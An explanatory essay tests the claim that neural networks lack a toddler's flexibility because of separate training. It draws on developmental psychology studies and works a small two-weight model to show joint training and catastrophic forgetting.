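# Do neural networks lack a toddler's flexibility in changing situations?

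## What does the argument say, and what would test it?

Neural networks are the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, including systems that label photographs, transcribe speech and hold conversations. Researchers have often compared them with young children. In one familiar comparison, a toddler can recognise a dog, say something about it and swipe a tablet, and can combine these abilities as a situation changes, while a neural network can do only the one job its makers trained it for. The usual explanation is that engineers train a network on each task separately. Evidence that networks have this weakness would not by itself show that separate training causes it.

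### Networks, weights, training and tasks

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function. For a unit with three inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and f is the activation function. Most networks arrange their units in layers. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguish an input layer that presents the data (the pixels of a photograph, say), hidden layers that transform it, and an output layer that produces a response such as a label or an action. In a network that names animals, one output unit might stand for "dog" and another for "cat",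 and the unit with the largest value decides the answer.

Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, uses the textbook example of recognizing handwritten digits from a large set of images, each labeled with the correct number. The network produces an answer for an image, the training program measures how far the answer is from the label, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The program repeats this for every image, going through the set many times. The basic idea dates back to at least 1958, when the US Navy unveiled the perceptron. It read holes punched in a card, predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right, and adjusted its weights according to whether the prediction was correct, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and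 That's OK* (2025) recounts. After training, most networks' weights stay fixed, however long people use them.

In machine learning, a task is a kind of input, a kind of output and a way of scoring the output. Naming the animal in a photograph, scored by the share of correct names, is a task. The person who sets a task partly decides where it ends and another begins. Predicting the next word of a text counts as a single task, although doing it well across a whole library requires grammar, some arithmetic and a fair number of facts. This matters because the argument depends on whether networks learn their tasks separately. Separate training means training a different network, with its own weights, for each task, while joint training means training one network, with one set of weights, on several tasks at the same time.

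### The argument and its history

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A toddler can recognise a dog, say something about it and swipe a tablet, and can mix these abilities as the situation changes.
2. State-of-the-art neural networks may do any one of these things well, but they cannot mix them as the situation changes.
3. They cannot because engineers train a network on each task separately.
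4. So neural networks lack the toddler's flexibility, and will go on lacking it for as long as engineers train them in this way.

The first half of the conclusion, that networks are inflexible, follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 is needed only for the second half, that separate training is the reason. One can therefore accept the first half and deny the second, and the best-known critics of neural networks mostly look for a different reason.

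Lake and colleagues trace the comparison with children back to Alan Turing, who suspected in 1950 that building and educating a "child-machine" would be easier than capturing adult thought. They argue that a network that recognises patterns finds features that predict a label or a reward, whereas a person builds a model of the world and uses it to explain what happens, imagine what might have happened and plan. They want machines to have some of what infants have early on: a rough physics, in which objects are solid and persist, and a rough psychology, in which other people have goals and beliefs. They also want machines that build new ideas out of old parts and get better at learning itself. They say they mean to build on the successes of neural networks, and they expect future networks to have many of the abilities they find missing.

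Marcus is more pessimistic about the method. The research group AI Impacts cites his 2018 paper under several headings in its catalogue of published arguments, *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. He argues that networks need too much data and have little capacity for transfer, which means doing better at one task because of what was learned on another. He also argues that they have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause, and that they extract statistical patterns where a person would learn an abstract rule. He proposes combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

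The rest of the AI Impacts list includes missing causal models, missing common sense and trouble with compositionality, the systematic building of complex meanings from simpler ones. For compositionality, the list cites Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988. It also includes arguments that don't depend on how neural networks work, such as that earlier researchers wrongly predicted human-level AI from the methods of their day. AI Impacts included whatever its staff found plausible or thought other researchers took seriously, so the list is a survey of opinion and doesn't argue for either side. Separate training isn't listed as its own obstacle, and the closest entry is the one on transfer.

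The emphasis on one task at a time is more common in shorter and more popular pieces. Blake Richards, a researcher at McGill University, told the magazine Nautilus that "AIs are optimized for one specific task" and do badly at a different one. The article gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has learned to load a dishwasher with plates and cups but goes wrong when someone adds pots and pans, which a child would probably find room for. TU Darmstadt's *Artificial intelligence is becoming more versatile* (2021) compares AI with a child who has learned to tidy away toys and quickly learns to tidy the kitchen. *AI no match for your average four year old*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes networks that recognise dogs as "very good one-trick ponies".

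Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, make the same point more carefully. They call a system narrow if it excels at particular tasks but cannot apply its resources much beyond them. They define general intelligence as the ability to use one core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. Their example of a narrow system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned from millions of games against itself but could not transfer any of that skill to another domain. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, extends the argument to chatbots and image generators, and bases much of it on the fixed inputs and outputs of every network.

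These criticisms were of the systems of their time, and a judgment about AlphaGo does not carry over to the systems of 2026. But researchers still compare AI with children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote in Scientific American in 2017 that the most powerful computers could not learn as well as a five-year-old, and she returned to the theme in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason as people do, and how researchers might measure machine cognition better.

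### Four claims inside premise 2

Premise 2 contains at least four claims, and any one of them could be true of a network while the rest are false. Writers easily shift from one to another. Within a few sentences, *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) calls for a move away from "task-specific" networks and for networks that learn continually, and observes that networks cannot combine abstract concepts as flexibly as people do.

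The simplest claim is that no single network has all the skills. One program names the dog, another produces the sentence and a third works the tablet. Sublime argues this way, taking the existence of three families of AI, for games, images and conversation, as proof that none of them is general. A single network that did all three jobs would refute the claim.

Someone might grant that a network has the skills a task needs and still deny that it can combine them. Suppose the task is to swipe through the photographs on a tablet until a dog appears and then say something about it. A network might name the dog in any photograph and swipe whenever instructed, yet fail when each swipe has to depend on what the last photograph showed. The ability in question is compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts that were each learned before. *Building compositional tasks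 with shared neural subspaces* (2025), a study that trained two monkeys to switch between three related tasks, gives the everyday example of telling whether a piece of fruit is ripe, a skill used in foraging, cooking and eating. The study also cites earlier findings that networks trained on several tasks reuse some of their internal parts across tasks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that networks can combine tasks. Two tasks can share the units that detect edges in an image, and the network may still fail the first time it has to do both tasks together.

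The claim that networks cannot adjust when the situation changes does not depend on whether they can combine skills, since a network with a single skill can fail in this way. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) describes networks that outplay people at the video game Breakout but do catastrophically badly after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels of the picture. Sublime reports something similar of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on the maps it had trained on, while even weak human players can handle a new map.

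A system can learn many tasks without being able to generalise to a new one, so a long list of skills does not answer this complaint. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play 57 Atari video games, but it could not have played a 58th without training on that one as well. That training would make the system broader but no better able to play a 59th.

The last claim is that networks do not go on learning. A child picks up new words and skills all day, while a network with fixed weights stays the same. Continual learning means learning from new experience throughout use while keeping earlier skills, and keeping those skills is the difficult part. Shevlin and colleagues describe how training on a new task, even a very similar one, could wipe out a network's solution to the previous task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. They also describe a partial remedy, locking the weights that matter most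 for the older task. A network that does not go on learning may still adjust to a new situation. Some networks change their behaviour in response to instructions or examples in the input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and the change lasts only while the input is present.

### The alleged cause and its predictions

If separate training causes a network to fail in one of these ways, joint training should remove the failure. A clean experiment would train a separate network for each of a set of tasks, then train a single network on all of them, using the same examples and the same total number of weights so that only the separation differs. The result supports premise 3 if the failure disappears under joint training and counts against it if the failure persists. If the failure shrinks by half, that suggests separate training is part of the cause.

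How much premise 3 predicts depends on which of the four claims it is applied to. Joint training fixes a lack of coverage almost by definition, provided the network manages to learn all the tasks, since a network trained on one task will not have three skills. The prediction about combining skills could well be wrong, so testing it would do the most to support or weaken the argument. The prediction about changed situations is weak, because a network that has learned 57 games jointly may or may not cope with new rules in one of them, and will do so only if it learned something transferable from the other 56. Joint training does not solve the problem of continual learning, because a jointly trained network's weights can be just as fixed after training as any other network's.

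In real experiments, joint training usually comes with a bigger network and more data, either of which might explain an improvement. It can also include examples that already combine the skills, such as captioned photographs, which involve both seeing and language. So it matters whether the jointly trained network saw dog photographs and tablet exercises only separately, or also practised swiping in search of dogs. If it succeeds only after such practice, it needed to rehearse that particular combination, whereas the toddler, according to the argument, can combine skills without such rehearsal.

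Engineers can also test the argument by training networks separately and then joining them. If the joined system handles the combined job, separate training is not enough to cause the failure.

The rival diagnoses lead to different predictions. If Marcus is right that networks need symbol manipulation, training one network on more tasks will not be enough. Lake and colleagues are more open to that approach, since they think a network might acquire some of the missing structure from earlier experience with related tasks. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen, in the Cognitive Science Society's *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*, does blame training for the inflexibility, but not only because networks are trained on each task separately.

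### Telling a combination failure from a weak part

A low score on a task that needs several skills does not show that a network has trouble combining them. In a talk, Marcus described a picture of a dog with a barbell. A network could probably recognise the barbell, but it might miss the dog because the ears stick out in a way that dogs' ears almost never do. If the network then produced a silly description of the picture, the cause would be its failure to recognise the dog.

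Simple arithmetic gives the score to expect when combining costs nothing. Suppose a network names the animal correctly in 90% of attempts, produces a fitting sentence in 90% and works the tablet correctly in 90%. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that failing at one makes failing at another neither more nor less likely. Then the network should get through a job that needs all three in

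0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of attempts. A drop from 90% to 73% looks like a difficulty with mixing skills and is nothing of the kind. Only a clearly lower score is a combination failure: failing a task that needs several skills more often than failures of the single skills would predict. Three imaginary networks show the difference.

| Network | Names the animal | Fitting sentence | Works the tablet | Expected on the combined job | Observed | Diagnosis |
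|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 72% | no trouble in combining |
| B | 98% | 97% | 55% | 52% | 52% | one weak part |
| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 50% | combination failure |

B and C score almost the same on the combined job, but they need different remedies. B needs more practice with tablets, while more practice on the single skills would help C very little.

The independence assumption is often false. A dark, blurred photograph makes an animal harder to name and harder to describe, so those two failures tend to occur on the same attempts, which raises the expected score. If all three kinds of failure always coincide, the network in the 90% example succeeds in 90% of combined attempts. If they never coincide, each spoils a separate 10% of attempts, leaving 70%. Single-skill failures therefore can't bring the true rate below 70%, however they overlap. Over 100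 attempts, a network whose true rate is 73% will commonly score four or five points higher or lower by chance, so a score of 68 is very weak evidence of anything beyond single-skill failures, while a score of 45 is strong evidence.

Each skill also needs to be measured under the conditions of the combined job. A network may name 90% of dogs in clean photographs but only 60% of those shown on a tilted, smudged screen. Its expected success rate on the combined job is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%. A tester who used the 90% figure for naming dogs would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to combine its skills, when it was only weak at one of them.

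Retries, by contrast, raise the expected score. An agent, meaning a model that acts in steps and receives the result of each action before choosing the next, may try again after a swipe does nothing. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, the agent's tablet skill rises from 90% to 99% and its expected score from 73% to 80%. An agent that scored 73% even with such retries would be doing slightly worse than expected from its separate skills.

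The toddler has to take the same test. A child who manages each of the three parts 90% of the time should also finish the combined job only about 73% of the time, and one who manages each part 70% of the time should finish it about 34% of the time.

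## How flexibly do toddlers handle changing situations?

Psychologists have studied each of the toddler's three skills, but mostly one at a time and in different children. The skills also change so much between the ages of about one and three that premise 1 can be false of a child at 14 months and roughly true of the same child at 30 months.

### Learning and stretching the word "dog"

Children usually say their first words around their first birthday and add others slowly for several months. Between about 17 and 24 months, many abruptly speed up to around six new words a day. They tend to start combining words soon after that, and around the same time they talk more about things that are out of sight. For example, a remark like "doggie gone" is more typical of a child approaching two than of a one-year-old, who will most likely just say "dog".

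Toddlers often use a word for things that adults have another word for, a habit psychologists call overextension. It is typical between the ages of about one and two and a half. Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020) give the example of a child who calls a squirrel "dog". Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in early language development*, followed six children from 12 to 20 months using a language diary. The children overextended only a third of their first 75 words, and a few common words learned early accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases.

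Rescorla sorted the cases into three types. In a categorical overinclusion, the child applies the word to a related kind of thing, as with the squirrel. In an analogical overextension, the likeness is looser, as it would be if a child called a furry slipper "dog". In a predicate statement, the child names something connected with what is in view. A child who looks at an empty dog basket and says "dog" may know that the basket isn't a dog, and may be commenting on it in the only way a one-word speaker can.

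Even the squirrel case doesn't show whether the child thinks the squirrel is a dog or just has no better word. Researchers can separate the two by testing what the child understands. Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, asked 99 children, in groups averaging 21 and 27 months, to find the puppet that matched a spoken word ("dog", "cat" or "cow"). When one puppet matched, the children clearly preferred it. When none did, they showed no preference among the puppets for two of the three words, including "dog". If a child thought "dog" covered other animals, we might expect the child to choose the most doglike puppet.

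*Young Toddlers' Word Comprehension Is Flexible and Efficient* (2013) gives similar evidence from pictures. One child called a picture of a mouth and teeth "lip-gloss", and the study tested whether such a child would still look at the picture on hearing "mouth". In general, toddlers did. In roughly the first second and a half after hearing a word, they spent 65% of the time looking at the right picture if they later used that word for it themselves, and 62% if they used a different one, a difference that could easily be chance. Bergelson and Aslin (2017) likewise conclude from the literature that the evidence for overextension is compelling in speech but far more limited in comprehension. Researchers still disagree about how closely the two match, but a toddler who says "dog" to a squirrel probably recognises animals better than she names them, so comparing her spoken labels with a network's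 labels would underrate her ability to recognise them.

By two and a half, children are also good at applying a new word to other things of the same kind. In a 2018 address, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, the psychologist Linda Smith imagined a two-year-old who watches one John Deere tractor at work and hears its name a few times. That child will very likely recognise antique tractors and other makes, and will not call a tank a tractor. Children do this largely by attending to shape and ignoring colour and size. They learn this habit in their first 30 months, and training exercises can bring it on six to ten months early.

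### Swiping a tablet

Most of the evidence on touchscreens comes from parents. In *Parental Reports on Touch Screen Use in Early Childhood*, Cristia and Seidl (2015) collected answers about 453 children in France aged 5 to 40 months, about a quarter of whom had never used a touchscreen. Of those who had, 71% tapped the screen, 68% flicked it (brushed it with a fingertip as if turning a page), 41% could press on an item and drag it, and 10% could pinch. 20% made a slow movement with several fingers, which the questionnaire called a "swipe". Most people use "swiping" through photographs to mean the flick, so 68% is the relevant figure for the toddler in the argument.

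An Irish survey, *Touch-screen technology usage in toddlers*, used 82 questionnaires about children between one and three. It gives a median age of 24 months for swiping and for unlocking a device, and 25 months for finding and using a particular feature. About a third of the children had all four skills surveyed. According to the INFANT Centre (2016), a research centre that publicised the results, 91% of the children could swipe. That share would be surprisingly high if half of all children learned to swipe only after their second birthday, so 24 months is probably the median age of the children who could swipe, and many of them will have learned earlier.

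Parents may overstate what their children can do, so Cristia and Seidl checked whether their answers were consistent. Puzzle apps usually require dragging, so children whose parents said they could drag should have been more likely to enjoy puzzles. They were, even after the researchers controlled for age and for each parent's general tendency to tick boxes. The families had visited a Paris laboratory and were probably better off than average.

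In *Toddlers Using Tablets*, Courage, Frizzell and colleagues (2021) gave 31 two-year-olds (average age just under 31 months) and 29 three-year-olds a puzzle app in which the child drags shapes to matching places on the screen, 47 pieces a day for three days. A correctly placed piece fades into the background with a musical trill, and a wrong one thumps and drifts back. With an adult beside them, all the children could search the screen, tap, slide, and drag and drop. The two-year-olds were clumsy, and 71% used several fingers to move a shape, 39% used the whole hand, and a fifth slapped the screen. But their average time fell from 5.75 minutes on the first day to 3.51 on the third, and they needed less prompting. Most of the children had used a tablet before, and nine in ten of the parents had a university degree, so the two-year-olds were probably not typical.

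Courage and colleagues also distinguished concept errors from motor errors. A child who drags a Christmas tree towards the square has made a concept error, while one who drags it towards the triangle but drops it on the way has made a motor error. On a wooden puzzle they did beforehand, the two-year-olds averaged 1.35 concept errors and 1.29 motor errors over seven pieces, so nearly half of their mistakes were motor errors. Someone who scored only finished placements would have put those down to poor understanding, much as a tester might conclude that network B in the earlier table had failed to combine its skills. In *Toddlers' Fine Motor Milestone Achievement Is Associated with Early Touchscreen Scrolling*, Bedford, Saez de Urabain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 715 parents and likewise linked touchscreen use to the development of hand control, although a survey like this can't show which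 helps the other.

### Putting skills together to help someone

The puzzle app already requires the child to combine two skills, seeing where a shape belongs and steering it there. But the app sets the goal and an adult explains it. Experiments on helping test flexibility better because the child has to notice what needs to be done.

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met was having trouble with something. In one, he carried a pile of magazines to a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. He looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, looked back and forth between the object and the child for the next ten, and then named the problem aloud ("My marker!", when he had dropped one). He never asked for help and gave no reward or praise.

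Each situation had a control version with the same objects but no problem to solve. In the control for the cabinet, the man bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of it. A child who just liked opening doors would have opened them in both versions. Each child saw five situations in the problem version and five others in the control version, so each comparison was between two different groups of 12 children.

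In six of the ten situations, including the cabinet, the children performed the helpful action more often in the problem version. They fetched things the man had dropped but not things he had thrown away. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, usually within about five seconds and before he had looked at them. Three young chimpanzees, tested on similar problems, helped only when a person was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the way to help obvious. If so, the cabinet is better evidence of flexibility, because the man's posture doesn't show what he needs the child to do.

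Later research supports the general finding. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024), a review, lists similar helping by children in their second year in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at rates that vary between cultures. Toddlers also help animals. In a University of Michigan study of 97 toddlers, the children handed over an out-of-reach treat or toy in 50% of cases when a dog was trying to get it and in 26% when the dog ignored it (The Independent, *Toddlers more likely to help dogs get treats than toys*). Henry Wellman, a psychologist who worked on the study, takes this to mean that young children understand a dog's goals (University of Michigan, *Toddlers instinctively bond with dogs, willing to help get treats*, 2023). He may be right, but the children may also have helped more because a dog straining towards a treat draws attention to it. The 2006 experiment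 is less open to this objection, because the man looked at the object in the control version too.

Toddlers help much less often than the familiar argument suggests. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (2023), an experimenter dropped a pen in front of 18-month-olds, and only about half of them picked it up for her. In four of Warneken and Tomasello's ten situations, children were no more likely to act for a man who had a problem than for one who didn't. A child may fail to help because she doesn't see what the adult wants, because she can't work out what would fix the problem, or because she would rather do something else. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (2018) concentrates on the second of these reasons. As with networks, the probabilities multiply, so a child who succeeds at each of the three steps 80% of the time will help only about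 51% of the time, even if she has no trouble combining skills. Nobody measured the steps separately in these children, so the experiments can't rule out trouble combining skills, but a helping rate of one half isn't evidence of it.

Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, use a story based on the cabinet experiment to show how much a toddler might need to know to help in such a scene. Macer, aged two, is building a tower of blocks while his father, Nick, wraps presents. Nick carries the presents to the hall closet and struggles to hold them all in one arm. He looks at Macer, who leaves his blocks, runs over, opens the door and holds it. Stefik and Price then list what Macer seems to know. Nick is an agent with a plan to put the presents in the closet. He needs both hands to hold them and one hand to open the door, so if he frees a hand, some will fall. His plan will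 fail without help, and Macer can open the door.

This is a useful list of what an engineer might have to provide, but it is weaker as a description of a toddler's mind, because Macer is fictional and a real child might not need everything on it. She might see a man heading for a closed door and know that doors have to be open before people put things behind them, without ever considering how many hands he has. The control version in the 2006 experiment rules out the explanation that the children just liked opening doors, but it doesn't show that they reasoned about hands and falling packages. Stefik and Price themselves quote a warning from the developmental psychologists Celia Brownell and Claire Kopp about the temptation to "adultomorphize" the toddler.

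It is also unclear how new these combinations were to the children. Warneken and Tomasello point out that many of the tasks, like the man, would have been unfamiliar. But most 18-month-olds have opened a cupboard, and many have helped with chores at home. The task most likely to be new was one in which a spoon fell through a hole in a box and the man, unaware of a flap in the side, tried in vain to reach it. Few children can have seen that box before, and they opened the flap for him. Even so, nobody has a full record of what the 24 toddlers did in their first 18 months, so the claim that they combine skills without rehearsal is only a reasonable guess.

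### Where young children get stuck

Psychologists usually use "cognitive flexibility" to mean the ability to switch one's thinking or attention between tasks or rules, typically because the demands have changed. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of flexibility. They class it as an executive function, one of the abilities people use to control their own thought and behaviour, alongside working memory and the ability to hold back a response. Young children do very badly on tests of cognitive flexibility.

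The earliest test uses a toy and two hiding places, A and B. An adult hides the toy at A several times, and the baby finds it there each time. The adult then hides it at B in full view, and babies of about eight to twelve months often reach for A again. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and most children no longer make it on this simple version of the test by the time they are toddlers.

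Three-year-olds make a similar error on a harder task, the Dimensional Change Card Sort, which the psychologist Philip Zelazo and colleagues developed. A child is given cards that differ in two ways, such as blue trucks and red flowers. An adult tells her to sort them by colour, for example, and then to sort the same cards by shape. According to Courage and colleagues, most three-year-olds keep sorting by the first rule, and most children can switch by the age of five. Three-year-olds often fail to switch even though they can state the new rule when asked. Zelazo proposes that the child knows both rules but can't yet bring them under a higher rule that determines which one applies. Others think she has trouble shifting her attention away from the feature she has just been using.

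On either explanation, this looks like a combination failure. Three-year-olds have little difficulty with a single sorting rule. If a child sorted correctly by colour 95% of the time, and by shape 95% of the time when she began with shape, she should sort one card by each rule correctly about 90% of the time. Most three-year-olds do far worse than that after the switch. So the fault commonly attributed to neural networks is well documented in children slightly older than toddlers. Separate training did not cause it, at least in the engineer's sense, because the same brain learned both rules within a few minutes.

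The cabinet task is probably easier than the card sort because the child hasn't just learned a habit that she now has to override. She responds suitably to a new situation, whereas the card sort requires a new response to a familiar situation. The phrase "as the situation changes" in Premise 1 covers both, but toddlers are far better at the first than at the second.

Toddlers also have trouble applying what they learn from a live person or a real object to a picture on a screen, or the reverse. Courage and colleagues describe this "transfer deficit" in children under about three. A toddler might learn to work a button on a tablet and then not know what to do with the same button on a toy. Repetition helps, and so does an adult or a device that responds to what the child does. The deficit mainly affects new learning. Toddlers evidently recognise pictures of things whose names they already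 know, since otherwise the experiments with pictured mouths and teeth would not have worked. A child who knows the neighbour's dog will therefore probably recognise a dog on a tablet, but if she learns about a new animal on the tablet, she may have trouble naming it at the zoo.

Toddlers' oddest mistakes are scale errors, the psychologist Judy DeLoache and her colleagues' name for serious attempts to sit on a doll's chair or climb into a toy car. Children make them mostly between about 18 and 30 months. The child plainly recognises the toy as a car and knows what people do with cars, but her sense of its size doesn't stop her from trying to get in. DeLoache proposes that the child briefly fails to coordinate recognising an object with planning an action on it. This may be the most instructive error for the comparison with networks, because it is a failure of coordination at exactly the age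 the argument is about.

### Which child to compare a network with

Writers who call networks less flexible than a toddler often have in mind abilities that children acquire years later.

| What the child has to do | When most children can do it |
|---|---|
| Look for a toy where it was last hidden | around the first birthday |
| Notice an adult's problem and act on it unasked | from about 18 months, though often only half the time |
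| Extend a new word from a single example | by about two and a half |
| Switch to a new sorting rule when told to | by five |
| Sort by two features at once, into four piles | between seven and eleven |
| Work out from "right" and "wrong" alone that the rule has changed | between about nine and eleven |

The last row describes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which nobody tells the test-taker the rule or when it changes. A network that fails such a test has a real limitation, but every toddler and most six-year-olds share it. A network does fall short of an 18-month-old if it can name objects and open doors but doesn't help a man with his arms full who bumps into a cabinet.

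A tester who expects a network to succeed in 95% of combined tasks because any toddler could do them is asking for much more than the 50% that 18-month-olds managed with a dropped pen. A network that also scores 50% may have reached that score differently. Some of the toddlers who left the pen on the floor surely could have picked it up but didn't care to, whereas a tester would usually count a network's inaction as a lack of ability.

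## Why can skills trained separately fail to combine?

The three-year-olds who failed to switch sorting rules had learned both rules with one brain, whereas a network trained on a single task has had no exposure to other tasks. According to premise 3, this is why networks can't combine their skills. The claim has a real mechanism behind it, and a model with only two weights can show most of how it works.

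### Two losses or one

Engineers call the error that training reduces the loss. A common way to calculate it is to take the difference between each output and its target, square it, and average the squares over all the examples. If the network for task A has weights w_A and the network for task B has weights w_B, separate training solves two unconnected problems:

minimise L_A(w_A)
minimise L_B(w_B)

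Joint training solves one problem with one set of weights:

minimise L(w) = L_A(w) + L_B(w)

Now take a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is a single unit without its activation function, and start both weights at zero. Task A has one example, with input (1,1) and target 2. Task B also has one, with input (1,0) and target 3. The losses are

L_A = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²
L_B = (w₁ − 3)²

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little, in proportion to the error and to the input on that weight's connection. On task A both inputs are 1, so the two weights rise together and stop at (1, 1). On task B the second input is 0, so w₂ never moves, and training stops at (3, 0). Each model is now perfect at its own task. But if an engineer merges them by averaging their weights, the result is (2, 0.5), which gives 2.5 on task A instead of 2, and 2 on task B instead of 3.

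Joint training from zero ends at (3,−1), which is right on both tasks. At first w₂ rises, because task A's answer is too low. Task B then keeps pushing w₁ up, which makes task A's answer too high, so training lowers w₂ to compensate.

| Training | Weights | Answer on A (target 2) | Answer on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
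| separate, then averaged | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| A, then B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| B, then A | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| joint | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 solves task A, including (3,−1), (0,2) and (10,−8). Training on A alone stops at (1,1) because that is the solution closest to where training started. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this general property of models like this one. Only task B's example could have singled out (3,−1), the solution that suits both tasks, and training on A did not include that example.

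Even joint training fails when two tasks require different outputs for the same input. If the input (1,1) had a target of 2 in one task and 3 in the other, no weights would satisfy both, and joint training would settle on 2.5. The model would need another input to indicate which task it was doing.

### Why separate networks don't pass information on

The hidden layers of a larger network produce an internal code, a pattern of values from which the output layer computes the answer. Training determines the answers but leaves the code largely unconstrained. Suppose the model for task A has one hidden unit, which adds the two inputs and sends the result, 2, to an output unit through a weight of 1. Doubling the hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the hidden value to 4 but leaves the answer the same. The loss is zero either way, but a second network connected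 to that hidden unit would receive 4 instead of 2. Two hidden units can also swap places, along with their connections, without changing the answers. So two networks trained separately, even on the same task, can easily end up with codes that don't match.

Their inputs and outputs may not match either. A network that names animals might take in a grid of pixels and produce one value for each of a hundred animals. A network that works a tablet might take in the positions of the buttons and produce a direction for the finger. The tablet network has no input that could receive the value for "dog", because its training examples never included one.

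Nothing in training would correct this. Backpropagation adjusts a weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, meaning how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Changing the naming network's weights can't affect how well a separate tablet network does in its own training, so

∂L_tablet / ∂w_naming = 0

whatever values the weights have. If one version of the naming network had a code that the tablet network could easily use, its loss would be no lower for that.

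Dividing a system into parts doesn't stop its skills from combining, provided that a single loss is used to train all the parts. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a system from 2017 that answered questions about pictures, such as how many objects had the same shape as the green one. One sub-network processed the picture, another processed the question, and a third used the question to compare pairs of places in the picture. Its makers trained all three together, so an error in the final answer changed the weights in every part. The system answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with about 93% for people.

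Those makers had examples of the combined job, but joint training by itself doesn't require any. The sum L_naming + L_tablet contains no term for swiping until a dog appears. Minimizing this sum forces one set of weights to serve both tasks, which may produce a common code as a by-product, but it doesn't directly reward using the result of one task in the other. To reward that, an engineer has to add a third term, with examples of the combined job. So the mechanism explains why separately trained skills may fail to combine, but it doesn't guarantee that jointly trained skills will combine.

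### Catastrophic forgetting

An engineer might train one model on task A and then on task B, instead of merging two finished models. Training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the weights go from (1,1) to (3,1). The model now outputs 4 on task A, which is 2 away from the target, as far off as the untrained model's output of 0. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use w₁ and the loss on B does not depend on performance on A.

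The damage depends on how the tasks' inputs overlap. If task A's input had been (0,1), training on A would have given (0,2), training on B would then have given (3,2), and the model would have been right on both. Evron and colleagues show that a linear model, which only multiplies and adds, is certain to keep the first of two tasks learned in turn, whatever the targets, only if the two tasks' inputs point in the same directions or at right angles to each other. After one round of training, worst-case forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1,1) and (1,0).

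Returning to the old task reduces forgetting. If the engineer keeps alternating between A and B, the model's answer on A after each round is 4, then 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and the weights approach the joint solution (3,−1). Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting always shrinks towards zero when a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle, as long as some set of weights solves them all. They also construct sequences in which each task appears only once and the model forgets almost everything.

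Most of the theory covers linear models of this kind. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the first explicit upper bounds on forgetting in neural networks. Evidence on how much real networks forget still comes mainly from experiments.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the original experiment in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 7, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 that include a 2. After one pass through the new sums, the network's score on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 57%, and after two passes to 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score was down to 1% after about ten passes and that by 15 the network could not answer any of the old sums. The network was not too small to learn addition,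 because the same kind of network had no trouble when the sums were mixed together.

The way the sums were encoded made the interference worse. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, explain that each digit switched on three neighbouring input units and that consecutive digits shared two of them. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 7 therefore shared six of their seven active input units, although their answers differ. Training on the second sum was bound to change most of the weights the first relied on.

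French attributes forgetting to this kind of overlap, both in the weights and in the internal codes. The same overlap also lets networks generalise. A network that stored every sum in separate weights would forget nothing, but it would have no basis for answering a sum it hadn't seen. Researchers in the 1990s found that codes with fewer active units reduced forgetting but worsened performance on new examples.

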